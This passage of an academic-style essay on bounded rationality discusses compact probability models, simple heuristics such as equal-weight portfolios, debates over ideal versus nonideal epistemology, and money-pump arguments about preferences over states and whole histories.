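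The same idea works for events over time. If the state at each moment depends only on the state just before it, a model with 100 possible states at each of ten moments needs 89,199 numbers (99 + 9 × 100 × 99) instead of almost 100¹⁰. Utilities can be compact too. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers a robot that cares about 20 features of the world. If each feature adds a fixed amount of value regardless of the others, the robot needs 40 numbers instead of 2²⁰.

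Probabilities that are stored compactly can still be hard to use. The coins and beliefs in the proof of NP-hardness also fit into a compact network, because a long consistency check breaks into small steps that each involve only a few propositions. Finding the probability of C in this network may still take an enormous number of steps. Millgram notes that a network without loops, in which at most one path connects any two propositions, can be updated quickly. Quick updating is not guaranteed in networks with many overlapping connections. Choosing a series of actions adds to the work, because the number of possible plans also multiplies with each step. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, designers of artificial agents usually have to add further shortcuts, such as ignoring the distant future.

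Compact models are also only as good as their assumptions about what depends on what. Pollock illustrates this with 300 numbered blocks on a table, half of them greasy. Pressing a block's button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove the block, earning $100 if the arm succeeds. The arm always succeeds with a dry block but only one time in ten with a greasy one. A person has 300 chances to press a button and may pay $1 between presses to see which blocks remain. Most people quickly find the best plan, which is to press each button once and never look. Each press gains 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 − 2 = $53 on average.

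Pollock says that a Bayesian network could not store this problem, because the chance of removing a block might be different for every set of blocks still on the table, and there are 2³⁰⁰ such sets. But people solve it by assuming that the other blocks make no difference, and a network with that assumption would be small. It is better to ask what justifies this assumption. Pollock's answer is that it is reasonable to treat propositions as independent until there is evidence that they are not. If he is right, people can build compact models without first checking all 2³⁰⁰ cases, though some of these models will turn out to be wrong.

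### When a simple rule does better

A simple procedure can save effort while making the choice somewhat worse, but the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple rules can also lead to better choices than complex ones, particularly in large worlds, where people do not know all the possibilities or their probabilities. Thorstad's *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* explains that this can happen because complex rules overfit, which means that they fit chance patterns in the data that will not last. An agent would then have reason to use the simple rule even if thinking took no effort.

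Suppose an investor wants to know how much the average monthly returns of two funds differ. The true difference is 0.1 percentage points, each fund's return varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the two vary independently. Ten years of data give an estimate with an average squared error of 2 × 5²/120, or about 0.42. Ignoring the data and assuming no difference gives a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01, about forty times smaller. Over ten years, the worse fund has the higher average return about 44% of the time. The estimate becomes more accurate than the assumption only after 5,000 months, or more than 400 years. If the true difference were one percentage point, ten years of data would be enough to make the estimate more accurate.

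Gigerenzer's best-known evidence comes from investment. The economist Harry Markowitz had shown how to choose a portfolio with the best balance of average return and risk, given exact figures for both. A much simpler rule is to divide the money equally among the available assets. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared equal division with 14 optimising models on seven datasets of monthly returns, including those for American industries, national stock markets, and groups of stocks sorted by company size and valuation. For each month, they estimated a model's inputs from a fixed number of preceding months, typically 120, formed the resulting portfolio, and recorded how it performed in the following month.

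The study compared the portfolios on three measures. The Sharpe ratio divides the average return above that of a safe investment by the standard deviation. The certainty-equivalent return is the safe return that an investor with a given dislike of risk would accept in exchange for the portfolio. Turnover is the amount of trading the portfolio requires. None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal shares on any measure. In simulations based on the American stock market, the basic optimising model and its extensions needed about 3,000 months of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50.

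Later work disputes how far the result extends. Kritzman, Page and Turkington's *In Defense of Optimization* (2010) attributes it to the short samples from which the models estimated average returns. They find that optimised portfolios usually do better than equal shares when the estimates come from longer samples, or even from rough but plausible guesses. Kirby and Ostdiek's *It's All in the Timing* (2012) argues that the original test concentrated on models prone to large estimation errors and heavy trading. The optimising strategies they designed to trade less beat equal shares even after high trading costs. Tu and Zhou's *Markowitz Meets Talmud* (2011) finds that combining equal shares with more sophisticated rules does better than equal shares alone in most of their tests.

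The original test is still good evidence that a sophisticated model with poorly estimated inputs can do worse than a simple rule. The replies show that the result depends on the data and the model, as one would expect from the view of Gigerenzer and his colleagues that a rule is rational only relative to an environment. Thorstad adds that a simple rule's failure in a laboratory is therefore no objection to it unless the rule also fails where people are supposed to use it.

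The test is weaker evidence against expected utility itself. An investor who dislikes risk and has no reason to expect one fund to behave differently from another should choose equal shares under the ordinary expected-utility rule. For this investor, putting 70% in one fund and 30% in the other is as good as the reverse. Splitting the money equally between these two plans puts 50% in each fund, which has the same average return and no more risk. Some of the 14 models used Bayesian methods to allow for uncertain estimates, so treating estimates as facts does not fully explain the problem. But their starting probabilities were standard choices from the financial literature, not the considered opinions of a particular investor.

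### Description, advice and standards

Critics draw at least three different conclusions from arguments about bounded rationality: that expected-utility theory describes people inaccurately, that it is a bad guide for their decisions, and that it is the wrong standard for judging them.

The evidence is strongest for the claim about description. Simon cites field studies in which businesses searched for options and settled for acceptable ones. Milton Friedman had argued that a theory's assumptions can be unrealistic if it predicts well enough for its purpose. Simon replied that economists who insist that businesses maximise are themselves satisficing when they accept a theory as good enough. He also denied that the theory's successful predictions support maximisation in particular. Gary Becker had shown that people would buy less of a good when its price rose even if they chose irrationally,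 because their money would not go as far. For example, shoppers who each spend a random share of $100 on apples, averaging one half, buy an average of 50 apples at $1 each and 25 at $2.

The advice to "maximise expected utility" is of little use to someone who can't follow it, and NP-hardness suggests that for some problems nobody can. But much useful advice comes from maximising within a simplified model. Simon mentions that American firms appear to have cut their inventories significantly by using formal methods to calculate when to reorder and how much. The investment test shows that such models are dangerous when they rely on figures nobody can estimate well. So the right advice depends on the problem, which is close to Simon's own view.

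Showing that the standard is wrong is harder. Thorstad thinks that cognitive limits should count in the same way as physical ones. Nobody is obliged to lift a five-ton boulder, and it may be irrational to walk from Oxford to London when there is a train, even for someone who can. He leans towards the view that there is only one kind of rationality, which takes cognitive limits into account, but leaves open the weaker view that ideal and bounded rationality are two compatible ways of judging people.

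However, the critics' evidence often relies on something close to expected utility. The satisficing seller's loss of $400 is a difference in expected sale price. The certainty-equivalent return in the investment test measures how good a portfolio is for an investor who weighs average return against risk. Simon accepted that deciding which of two procedures is more rational usually requires a broader criterion that covers both. An expected-utility theorist can therefore agree that equal shares was the better rule and explain its success by the returns and risks it produced.

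On Thorstad's approach, a critic can accept this and still reject the standard for individual choices and beliefs. A good procedure will sometimes produce inconsistent beliefs, and one that never did might waste far more effort than it saved. If beliefs are rational whenever a good procedure produces them, those inconsistent beliefs are rational and the usual consistency requirement is false. If theorists judge beliefs separately from the procedure, the inconsistency is still a fault, but the agent could have avoided it only by using a worse procedure.

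## The case for a standard that no real agent meets

A defender of expected utility can accept that nobody has exact probabilities for every detail of the world, but deny that this counts against the theory. On this view, the theory describes perfect rationality, and people fall short of it. Whether this defence works depends on what sort of idealisation an exact probability is.

### Simplification and perfection

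In *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022), Jennifer Carr distinguishes two senses of "idealisation". A descriptive idealisation is a simplifying assumption, as when physicists imagine a frictionless plane. A normative idealisation describes something perfect, such as a perfectly rational believer. A person who believes a contradiction seems to have made a mistake, whereas nobody thinks a real ramp is defective because it has friction. Carr defends ideal epistemology, the study of what perfectly rational believers with unlimited computing power would believe, and considers it ideal in both senses. She adds that its norms are real norms that people break, rather than approximations to the real ones.

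Carr's list of these norms includes infinitely precise degrees of belief. Some ideal epistemologists reject some of the norms, but Carr notes that they don't do so because the norms are too hard to meet. The difficulty of having exact probabilities therefore doesn't settle whether having them is a perfection.

In one example, exact probabilities seem to be an advantage. In *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality*, Hughes imagines having a large, complex body of evidence that makes rain in Paris next Wednesday exactly 0.67745 likely. SuperMind, a mind without limits, would believe this figure, but Hughes can only work out that the probability is between 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose rain would cost each of them 10, and full insurance costs 6. The insurance is worth buying if the probability of rain is above 0.6, so SuperMind buys it, with an expected gain of 10 × 0.67745 − 6 = 0.7745. Hughes can't work out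 whether to buy it, because his range includes values above and below 0.6. He could share SuperMind's advantage if he could think better.

Better thinking would not help with the stranger's bag of toothpaste and jellyfish. If Joyce is right about that case, an exact probability there could only be a simplification, not a perfection. A full description of the world includes some details whose probability good evidence may fix exactly, such as whether a particular atom will decay within the hour. It also includes details such as whether the next passenger on the platform is wearing odd socks, and the commuter probably knows nothing that fixes an exact probability for that. A theorist who treats exact probabilities for all such details as a perfection must claim that evidence always fixes a number. Because this claim is about evidence, imagining a more powerful mind does not support it.

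Even when evidence fixes an exact probability, most of its digits rarely affect the choice. Rounding a probability to two decimal places changes it by at most 0.005, which changes the value of insurance against a loss of 10 by at most 0.05. Rounding can therefore lead to the wrong choice only when the values of buying the insurance and going without it are within 0.05 of each other.

### Carr's defence of the ideal

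Critics complain that norms nobody can meet are pointless, because a careful reader of the evidence fails them just as a conspiracy theorist does. Carr answers with a comparison to library rules. Borrowers must return books on time, pay the fines if they have overdue books, and answer calls from the collections agency if they have unpaid fines. Someone with an overdue book has broken the first rule but still has the second to follow. Similarly, Carr suggests, people ought never to forget their evidence, but if they do, their degrees of belief ought to fit what they remember. Both requirements use the same ranking of states of mind from better to worse, and differ only in which of the agent's limitations they take as given.

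In an objection about political ideals that also applies here, the economist Amartya Sen argued that a hiker can compare two mountains without knowing which is the tallest in the world. Carr replies that only the top of her ranking is "normatively robust", meaning that it does not depend on convention or on the context in which someone makes the judgement. She argues that the lower parts do depend on these things, because people learn from one another's testimony and so need shared standards of reasoning. Nobody can master every valid rule of inference, so a community has to settle on a manageable selection.

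She illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci. A man infers in a single step, from the basic axioms of arithmetic, that every natural number is the sum of four squares. The inference is valid, so it can never lead him from truth to falsehood, yet most people would call the result a lucky guess. A community that had selected different rules might have accepted the inference. A mind without limits could use every valid rule, so it would not have to select among them.

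This defence works better for logic than for exact probabilities. Carr also imagines one person who must see 23 quokkas with black noses, and none without, before being 80% confident that all quokkas have black noses, and another who needs to see only 19. Neither has made a logical error, and unlimited computing power would not make them agree. If the choice between their standards is only a matter of convention, the exact probabilities that follow from those standards are partly conventional too, even for an ideal mind. Carr recognises this in a footnote, where she says that objective Bayesianism, which places strong limits on rational starting probabilities, might then belong partly to nonideal epistemology. She isn't convinced that the choice is conventional. But unless some fact makes 23 or 19 the right number, her argument supports exact probabilities less well than logical omniscience.

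### Norms or modelling conveniences

Mark Colyvan argued in *Idealisations in normative models* (2013) that many supposed norms of rationality are conveniences that make a model easier to use. Roussos (2021) gives a general account of this kind in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*. He compares philosophers who use probability theory to say how people should think with a biologist who describes all the fish in a pond with one equation. Both knowingly misdescribe their subject. Philosophers justify some of their distortions, such as the assumption that preferences are transitive, by saying that people ought to be that way.

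Theorists can justify other idealisations as scientists do, and Roussos takes three such justifications from Alan Musgrave. A distortion may be too small to matter, as with rounding errors in the price of insurance. Theorists may limit a model to cases with negligible distortion, such as casino bets, where the chances are known and exact. Or they may accept a serious distortion for now because the problem is too hard without it. For example, they might use a single probability for the toothpaste and hope to replace it with a range later.

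None of these reasons makes exactness a norm, and Roussos counts the completeness and continuity of degrees of belief as simplifications. He thinks logical omniscience may come from combining a norm with a simplification. The norm might be that people should never be less confident of a conclusion than of a premise they know entails it. The simplification would be that they know every entailment. Together, these assumptions make the people in the model logically omniscient, but a theorist who adopts both need not think that real people should be.

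Roussos supports his account with a dilemma. If the theory is not a model, philosophers must take each of its assumptions literally. If logical omniscience is a requirement, then mathematicians were irrational not to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem was true before anyone had proved it, which Roussos finds plainly wrong. If it isn't, the theory contains a falsehood and provides no way to separate its false claims from its true ones. Carr could answer that the mathematicians did fall short of perfect rationality. The dilemma is more troubling for a defender of completeness, which even sympathetic theorists such as Bradley do not regard as a requirement.

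People who treat the theory as a model need a guide to which of its features they should take seriously. Roussos calls this guide a key, like the key to a map. When an agent's opinions are incomplete, he suggests reading the model's exact probabilities as one way of filling the gaps. If the gaps could be filled in several ways, people can rely on the comparisons the agent actually makes, such as the commuter's judgement that the train is more likely than the car to be on time, but not on precise values such as 0.9.

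Conclusions that depend on precise values need more testing. Roussos gives a cautionary example from voting theory. Simulations suggested that larger electorates were more likely to produce cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but they assumed that every ranking of the candidates was equally common. Christian List proved that the chance of a cycle disappears as the electorate grows if there are suitable systematic departures from this assumption, even slight ones. The commuter can likewise check how much error a conclusion tolerates. In the version with ten-minute delays, the train beats the car only if its probability is above 0.94, so an estimate of 0.9 leaves some room for error, while 0.939 would leave almost none.

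Roussos (2024), in *Daniel Greco's Idealization in Epistemology*, reviews a book in which Greco expects even less of any single model. Greco recommends modest modelling, which means working with a collection of partial models and giving up on one that covers everything. A modest modeller makes sure that whatever should be uncertain in a particular decision problem is uncertain in the model, but does not promise that the model will handle every further complication. The modeller therefore needs no probabilities for details that the problem leaves out. The result resembles one of Savage's small worlds, without the claim that a perfect model of the grand world underlies it.

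Roussos thinks Greco sometimes relies on the ambiguity between the two meanings of "ideal". Greco resists the call for separate models of "non-ideal agents like us", arguing that every model of belief simplifies. But someone who asks for such models may want to study how people reason illogically, while agreeing that they ought to be logical, and the reply that all models simplify does not help with that. Readers cannot tell from the mathematics alone which meaning a theorist has in mind, since economists use Savage's first axiom as a rough description of behaviour and philosophers use it as a requirement.

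It is also harder to say when a normative model has served its purpose. A biologist can test a model by counting the fish, whereas philosophers, according to Roussos, test theirs against considered judgements about what is rational. People who disagree about the toothpaste differ in those judgements.

### "Ought implies can"

A short argument seems to show that exact probabilities cannot be a requirement of any kind.

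1. If rationality requires something of people, they can do it.
2. People cannot have exact probabilities for every minute detail.
3. So rationality does not require them to.

The argument works only if "can" means the same thing in both premises, and its meaning varies widely with context. Hughes quotes an example from David Lewis, who said that he could speak Finnish in the sense that, unlike an ape, he had the right larynx and nervous system, but not in the sense that would let him work as an interpreter in Helsinki. The second premise is true if we hold the human brain fixed. The first must then mean that rationality never requires more than a human brain can manage.

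Carr tests this premise against the case of people with somatoparaphrenia, the delusion that one of their own limbs belongs to someone else. When shown proof that the limb is theirs, they invent elaborate stories about its owner. They seem unable to believe the truth, yet their delusion is a standard example of irrationality. Carr allows that they can believe the truth in a weaker sense, because they have all the concepts needed to believe it, so her example refutes only the stronger versions of the premise.

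Hughes accepts only part of the premise. He denies that people may keep a belief just because they cannot give it up. Someone whose brain is wired to favour evidence for their existing opinions on certain topics is still irrational about those topics. But he accepts that nobody has to form a belief they could not form reliably, and this is enough for the conclusion about exact probabilities. If Hughes settled on 0.67745 for rain in Paris, he would be guessing, so believing that figure would be irrational. He should believe only that the probability is between 0.5 and 0.8.

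On Carr's account, the argument shows only that people ought not to have exact probabilities given their limitations. It does not apply to the ideal, which does not take those limitations as given. Similarly, a borrower whose books are due at 6.00 ought to return them by then, even if she is an hour from the library at 5.40. Given where she is, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine.

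If the ideal ignores what people can do, a critic may ask why it doesn't also require them to know everything, including whether the trains will run tomorrow. Carr answers that rationality may depend only on what is in the agent's mind. She also argues that a requirement to believe every truth defeats itself. Suppose the trains will run and the commuter is unsure whether they will. The requirement would have the commuter believe both truths, but firmly believing that the trains will run would end the uncertainty and make the second belief false.

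Whether falling short of the ideal makes a person less rational remains in dispute. Hughes thinks it does not. He compares himself, when he suspends judgement on a theorem he could never prove, to someone with poor eyesight who won't say how many fingers an optician is holding up. That person is no less rational than someone who can see the fingers. The comparison is a persuasive argument against blaming Hughes, but a person with poor eyesight still does worse on the eye test. We can use an ideal to measure what a person loses through a limitation, such as the expected gain of 0.7745 that Hughes misses if he doesn't buy the insurance, without implying that he reasoned badly.

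### Which limits count

A theory of bounded rationality has to say which limitations it takes as given. Carr observes that people usually accept a limited memory as an excuse, but not bias or an inflated opinion of one's own driving. Yet all three are widespread, and people can partly overcome each of them with effort. She concludes that convention or context must decide which limitations the theory takes as given.

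Thorstad proposes to hold fixed a person's cognitive architecture, the features of the mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. This includes the capacity of working memory but not its contents at a given moment. It also excludes an inflated opinion of one's driving, because the same mind could have reached a better opinion from the same evidence. Thorstad admits that his line may not be perfectly sharp, but points out that most philosophers accept a distinction between culpable and innocent ignorance without agreeing where it lies. He also denies that bounded rationality has to rest on convention. A theorist could instead judge ways of thinking by how much accuracy or value they produce, and allow for individual differences in ability.

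His proposal separates Carr's examples well, but it might excuse too much. A hardwired bias that affected every topic throughout a person's life would seem to be part of the architecture. Hughes would still call the resulting beliefs irrational because they are unreliable.

Hughes has trouble drawing the boundary between good and bad excuses for not believing something. A taxi driver on a busy roundabout, asked for 9 × 12, may reasonably decline to think about it, although he could pull over and work it out. Hughes therefore considers only what the driver could reliably believe while still concentrating on the road. But he does not want to excuse someone who ignores overwhelming evidence that a friend is a murderer, on the grounds that they couldn't accept it while believing what they want to believe. He says he doesn't know why concentrating on the road is a good excuse and wishful thinking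 is a bad one. This difficulty supports Carr's view that the boundary is unclear, but an unclear boundary is not an argument for exact probabilities.

Thorstad also separates a perfect state from a standard of judgement. In his version of ideal epistemology, Robert Pasnau starts from the most perfect state that beings like us could reach and asks how much of it to expect in ordinary life. Thorstad prefers to start with a rule for judging what people do, such as that they should use the most reliable inference method available to them. He cites Howes and colleagues, cognitive scientists who consider a bounded agent rational if it maximises expected utility given its architecture and its task. An agent can fully meet this standard while being far from perfect. Expected utility is still the measure of success, but the agent's limitations determine which ways of thinking it can choose from.

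### Whether coming closer to the ideal helps

An unreachable ideal could still guide people if getting closer to it always made them better off. The philosopher Julia Staffel, partly in work with Glauber De Bona, argues that getting closer to coherence can bring measurable benefits. Daoust, in *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals*, thinks Staffel and De Bona give good reasons for approximating some requirements of coherence.

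An example shows two such benefits. Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.5. The agent will pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it does not. Together, the tickets cost £1.20 and always pay £1. The table shows what happens as the agent lowers both probabilities equally. The error is the sum of the squared differences between each probability and the truth value of its proposition, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false.

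| Rain | No rain | Sure loss | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 20p | 0.340 | 0.740 |
| 0.65 | 0.45 | 10p | 0.325 | 0.725 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0p | 0.320 | 0.720 |

Each step reduces both the sure loss and the error, whether or not it rains, so the agent benefits even without becoming fully coherent. Other ways of becoming coherent can increase the error. If the agent lowered only the probability of rain, to 0.5, its probabilities would be coherent and the sure loss would disappear, but the error if it rains would rise from 0.34 to 0.5.

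A related difficulty, which economists call the problem of the second best, is that when people cannot meet one requirement of an ideal, meeting the others may make things worse. Daoust gives an example in which the evidence shows that a proposition has an objective probability of 0.5, but some limitation leaves the agent believing it to degree 0.6. Coherence then requires a degree of belief of 0.4 in its negation, which gives an expected error of 0.52 by the measure used in the table. If the agent instead believed the negation to degree 0.5, as the evidence supports, the two degrees of belief would add up to 1.1, but the expected error would be 0.51.

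Correcting an error can also lead to a worse decision. In the version of the commuter's choice with ten-minute delays, the train has a 0.9 probability of being on time and is worth 9, while the car has a 0.7 probability and is worth 9.4. Suppose the commuter is too optimistic about both and uses probabilities of 0.96 for the train and 0.9 for the car. The train then seems to be worth 9.6 and the car 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8, so the commuter rightly drives. The commuter then hears a traffic report and corrects the car's probability to 0.7. The car now scores 9.4 against the train's 9.6, so the commuter takes the train, which is actually worth 0.4 less than the car.

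The commuter's probabilities have nevertheless improved, judged by a principle that Carr discusses in connection with Staffel's approach. Under this principle, one set of degrees of belief is better than another if every degree of belief in it is at least as close to the ideal as its counterpart and at least one is closer. The principle may be right about beliefs, but beliefs that are better in this sense do not guarantee better choices.

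A defender of the ideal can reply that the correction still reduced the commuter's risk. Someone who picks the option with the higher estimate can lose at most the sum of the errors in the two estimates. These errors were originally 0.6 for the train and 0.4 for the car, so the commuter could have lost up to 1. The report lowered that limit to 0.6. The original errors were harmless only because they happened to cancel, and a commuter who knew this could have corrected both.

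Reducing both errors by the same proportion would also have been safe. Halfway to the correct probabilities, the commuter would value the train at 9.3 and the car at 9.6. The gap between the scores changes at a constant rate as the errors shrink, so an option that is ahead at the start and at the end is ahead throughout. But to reduce the errors this way, the commuter needs at least a rough idea of how large each one is.

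*Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026), a reply to Carr, argues that anyone who wants robust norms must confirm that the central results of idealised epistemology also hold in other contexts. It also argues that theorists need nonideal frameworks to capture the fundamental nature of epistemic norms, whereas Carr thought only ideal epistemology could do this. The commuter's case supports the demand to check results in other contexts, because full correction leads to the best choice and partial correction does not.

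Daoust identifies a further problem, which is that some people have no ideal counterpart to approach. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, a philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. About 80% judged it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose someone learns that they made this mistake and starts to rely on experts for questions about probability. To measure how close this response is to the ideal, a theorist must compare the person with a perfectly rational agent who has the same information. But a perfectly rational agent never reasons irrationally, so it cannot know that it has made such a mistake.

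Daoust considers replacing the counterpart with an ideal adviser, who could know about the person's mistakes without having made them. He objects that such an adviser would probably recommend quick rules of thumb rather than the complicated rules of Bayesian epistemology, so the advice would not explain why the Bayesian ideal matters. He concludes that approximation can justify the ideal in many cases but not all.

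The adviser may be more useful than the objection implies, because an adviser's own probabilities can differ from the advice. An adviser who knew that the commuter always overrates the trains might give the trains a 0.9 chance of being on time, but tell the commuter only to be a little less hopeful. The adviser could still use the 0.9 figure to judge how well this advice worked. But even an ideal adviser might have no exact figure for the toothpaste.

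## Do complete histories need more idealisation than states at a time?

An agent may have preferences about the world at one moment and about how events unfold over years. Decision theorists often blur the two by writing that an agent "prefers B to A" without giving a date for A or B. The blogger nostalgebraist complained about this in *a confusion about preference orderings*. A commenter called fbacus replied that, strictly speaking, preferences concern complete histories, and that anything coarser is a useful approximation. Nostalgebraist thought this would disconnect the theory from real decisions. The dispute began with money pumps, which seem to work only if the agent's preferences about states stay fixed while it trades.

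### Paying to go round in a circle

Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz calls such preferences cyclical. In the standard argument against them, a trader charges the agent a small fee for each swap from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. The agent wants every swap but ends up with what it started with and less money. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that this argument covers only cycles. It does not apply to an agent that prefers B to A and C to B but is indifferent between A and C, although that agent also violates transitivity.

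Nostalgebraist objects that if A, B and C describe everything the agent cares about, an agent that cycles back to A is exactly as well off as before. If the agent also cares about money, these descriptions are incomplete. The agent then doesn't return to its original situation, and it could have foreseen this and stayed put. Planning ahead often requires taking a step for the worse. For example, an agent that prefers C to A and A to B, but can reach C only through B, should go to B. An agent too short-sighted to avoid the money pump would also miss this route, so nostalgebraist attributes the loss to short-sightedness rather than cyclic preferences.

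Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, calls this the foresight response and designs a modified pump to avoid it. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends such arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence. It lists foresight among the influential objections, along with the idea that an agent could avoid being pumped by sticking to a plan.

But foresight does not always protect the agent. One commenter on nostalgebraist's post imagines a customer in a pizza restaurant who cares only about which pizza they eat and how much money they have left. The customer has cyclical preferences about flavours A, B and C, and has ordered A. The waiter offers a known number of times to change the order for $1. The commenter thinks the customer would refuse every offer except the last.

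This seems to be a mistake, at least if each offer is for the next flavour in the cycle and the customer cares more about flavour than about a dollar. Suppose there will be three offers. The customer will accept the last one, whatever flavour they have by then. On the second, a customer who still has A will end up with B by refusing and C by accepting. They prefer C, so they accept. The same reasoning applies to the other flavours, so the customer will accept both of the last two offers. On the first offer, then, refusing leads to C for $2 and accepting leads to A for $3. The customer prefers A to C and accepts, paying $3 to end up with the original pizza despite foreseeing every step. Rabinowicz's title refers to agents of this kind. A customer who could resolve to refuse all three offers would keep both the pizza and the money, but it is as disputed here as it was for Elga's two bets whether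 a rational agent may bind itself in this way.

Foresight also requires knowing which trades are coming. Another commenter describes an agent with a voucher that will pay out A on some future date. A stranger offers a voucher for B in exchange for this one and a little cash, and the agent doesn't know whether anyone will offer another trade. If its preference for B over A guides its actions at all, the agent should accept. A second stranger may then offer C for B, and a third A for C.

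### Shirts for next Monday

Fbacus's first reply was that an agent who willingly travels from A to B to C and back may like histories that contain such a trip. Under orthodox theory, this agent would not be irrational, even if it paid for every round trip. Preferring one state to another at one time doesn't commit anyone to the same preference at a different time.

Nostalgebraist made three objections to this view. The first was that it makes nonsense of money pumps, which assume that preferences stay fixed over time or change only in some specified way. The second was that nobody chooses between two complete accounts of the rest of their life. Someone who had to would have no ready-made preference and would have to work one out from their feelings about the events in each life. The third was that the view permits almost anything, because it treats each history as a single item. An agent's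 tastes could change wildly from one moment to the next without violating the theory. Nostalgebraist wrote that all that would be left is "a bit of dull, trivial, and unmotivated mathematics".

Fbacus answered the first charge with an example about shirts. Suppose someone likes to wear green at weekends and red on weekdays, and pays $1 to swap shirts every Saturday and every Monday. This costs $2 a week, but they prefer it to keeping the money and wearing red all week. A theory that ranked only "wearing red" and "wearing green", without dates, would describe this person as changing their mind twice a week.

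Now suppose that, on weekdays, this person also prefers yellow to red and green to yellow, while still preferring red to green. They hold a ticket for a red shirt next Monday. They exchange it for a ticket for a yellow shirt, exchange that for a green one, and then pay $1 to exchange the green one for a red one. They will wear red next Monday, as they would have without trading, but they will have $1 less. "Red next Monday" and "red next Monday with $1 less" are both large groups of complete histories, and the person prefers the first, so the money pump works on preferences over histories.

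It needs several assumptions:

- The person cares only about money and about which colour they wear on which day. If they enjoy trading, or regret giving up the yellow shirt, then red after three trades is a different outcome from red after none.
- They prefer red with $1 less to green. If $1 is too much, the trader needs a smaller fee. *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* objects that a small enough fee may not exist. The trader could charge $1 with a low probability instead, but would need some physical way of producing that probability.
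- Their tastes about next Monday stay the same during the trades.
- They either do not foresee the later trades or, like the pizza customer, foresee them and trade anyway.

Fbacus states the first two assumptions in slightly different terms and considers the first safe for human beings. That seems right for shirts, but less clear for gifts, jobs or friends, where people often care about what they gave up. For an agent that enjoys going in circles, fbacus suggests testing its preferences about whether to go in circles during some future period. If those preferences form a cycle, a trader could exploit them instead.

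The first charge therefore fails in the form nostalgebraist gave it, but fbacus concedes that the pump shows cyclical preferences are costly only for agents whose preferences have this extra structure. The requirement that preferences form no cycles applies to all agents, so it needs some other support. One commenter proposes that the real fault is indecision. Asked to choose among A, B and C, an agent with cyclical preferences will want to change any answer it gives. This objection does not depend on trades or time, and it applies equally to states and histories.

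### Counting the numbers

fbacus replies to the second charge that a theorist can coarse-grain histories, grouping together those that differ only in details the agent does not care about, such as what the universe was like five billion years ago. Nobody has exact probabilities for such details, but fbacus points out that nobody has them for the minute details of a single moment either. Any model has to idealise here, and fbacus sees no problem specific to histories.

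We can test this claim by counting. Suppose the world has ten possible states and lasts for ten periods. An agent that cares only about the state at one time needs ten utilities. Two of them just set the scale, as 0 and 10 did for the commuter, so 8 carry information. There are 10¹⁰ possible histories, so an agent that may value each one differently needs almost ten billion such utilities. The agent also needs a new set of probabilities for every plan it considers. Because they must add up to 1, it needs to specify 9 for the states at one time and 9,999,999,999 for the histories.

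Two common assumptions reduce these numbers enormously. The first is that each period adds its own value to the total and that later periods count for less at a constant rate. If r(s) is the value of spending a period in state s, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, then the utility of a history is

u = r(s₁) + γ × r(s₂) + γ² × r(s₃) + … + γ⁹ × r(s₁₀).

This formula uses ten values of r and one value of γ. Two of the r values fix the scale, so 9 numbers carry information. The second assumption, common in compact models of events over time, is that the next state depends only on the present one. If this dependence is the same in every period, the process is a fixed Markov chain. Specifying it takes 9 probabilities for the first state and 9 for the state after each of the ten, or 99 in all.

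| What the agent values | Utilities that carry information | Probabilities for one plan |
|---|---|---|
| The state at one time | 8 | 9 |
| Complete histories, with no further assumption | 9,999,999,998 | 9,999,999,999 |
| Complete histories, with discounted values and a fixed Markov chain | 9 | 99 |

The first row understates what an agent needs in order to value only states at a time. An agent that cares only about the state in period ten still has to work out how its acts in earlier periods affect that state, and it would use the same Markov chain to do so. It needs 8 utilities and 99 probabilities. The agent that values whole histories needs only one more number, the discount factor.

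Numbers as large as the billions in the second row can also arise from describing a single moment. A description with 34 independent yes-or-no features distinguishes 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, possible states, which is more than the number of histories in the example. Fbacus is therefore right that histories do not introduce a new kind of idealisation. But for any given description of a moment, histories need far more idealisation of the same kind unless some assumption connects the periods.

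Even with such an assumption, histories can require more precision, because small errors build up. With a discount factor of 0.99, a benefit of 100 received 100 periods from now is worth about 37 today. With a factor of 0.98, it is worth about 13. An agent that can't tell which factor it has can still compare benefits a few periods apart, but may not know whether to make a sacrifice for the distant future. Errors in probabilities build up in the same way. Someone interested only in tomorrow could ignore the difference between a 1% and a 2% daily chance that a machine breaks down, but the machine's chance of surviving 100 days is about 37% in the first case and 13% in the second.

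### What separate periods leave out

The discounted formula assumes separability over time, meaning that the value of what happens in one period does not depend on what happens in the others. Nostalgebraist's account, in which people would compare whole lives by adding up their feelings about particular events, seems to make a similar assumption.

Many ordinary preferences violate it. Suppose someone who wants variety will have soup or curry for lunch today and tomorrow. They prefer soup then curry to soup twice, so by the formula curry must be worth more than soup. They also prefer curry then soup to curry twice, so soup must be worth more than curry. No values of r fit both preferences.

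Richard Ngo gives two further examples in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). One is an author who wants at least one person to read their book in every year of the next thousand. The other, which he credits to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, is a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end. The musician would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Ngo adds that people who value virtue or duty tend to care about how things come about as well as the states that result.

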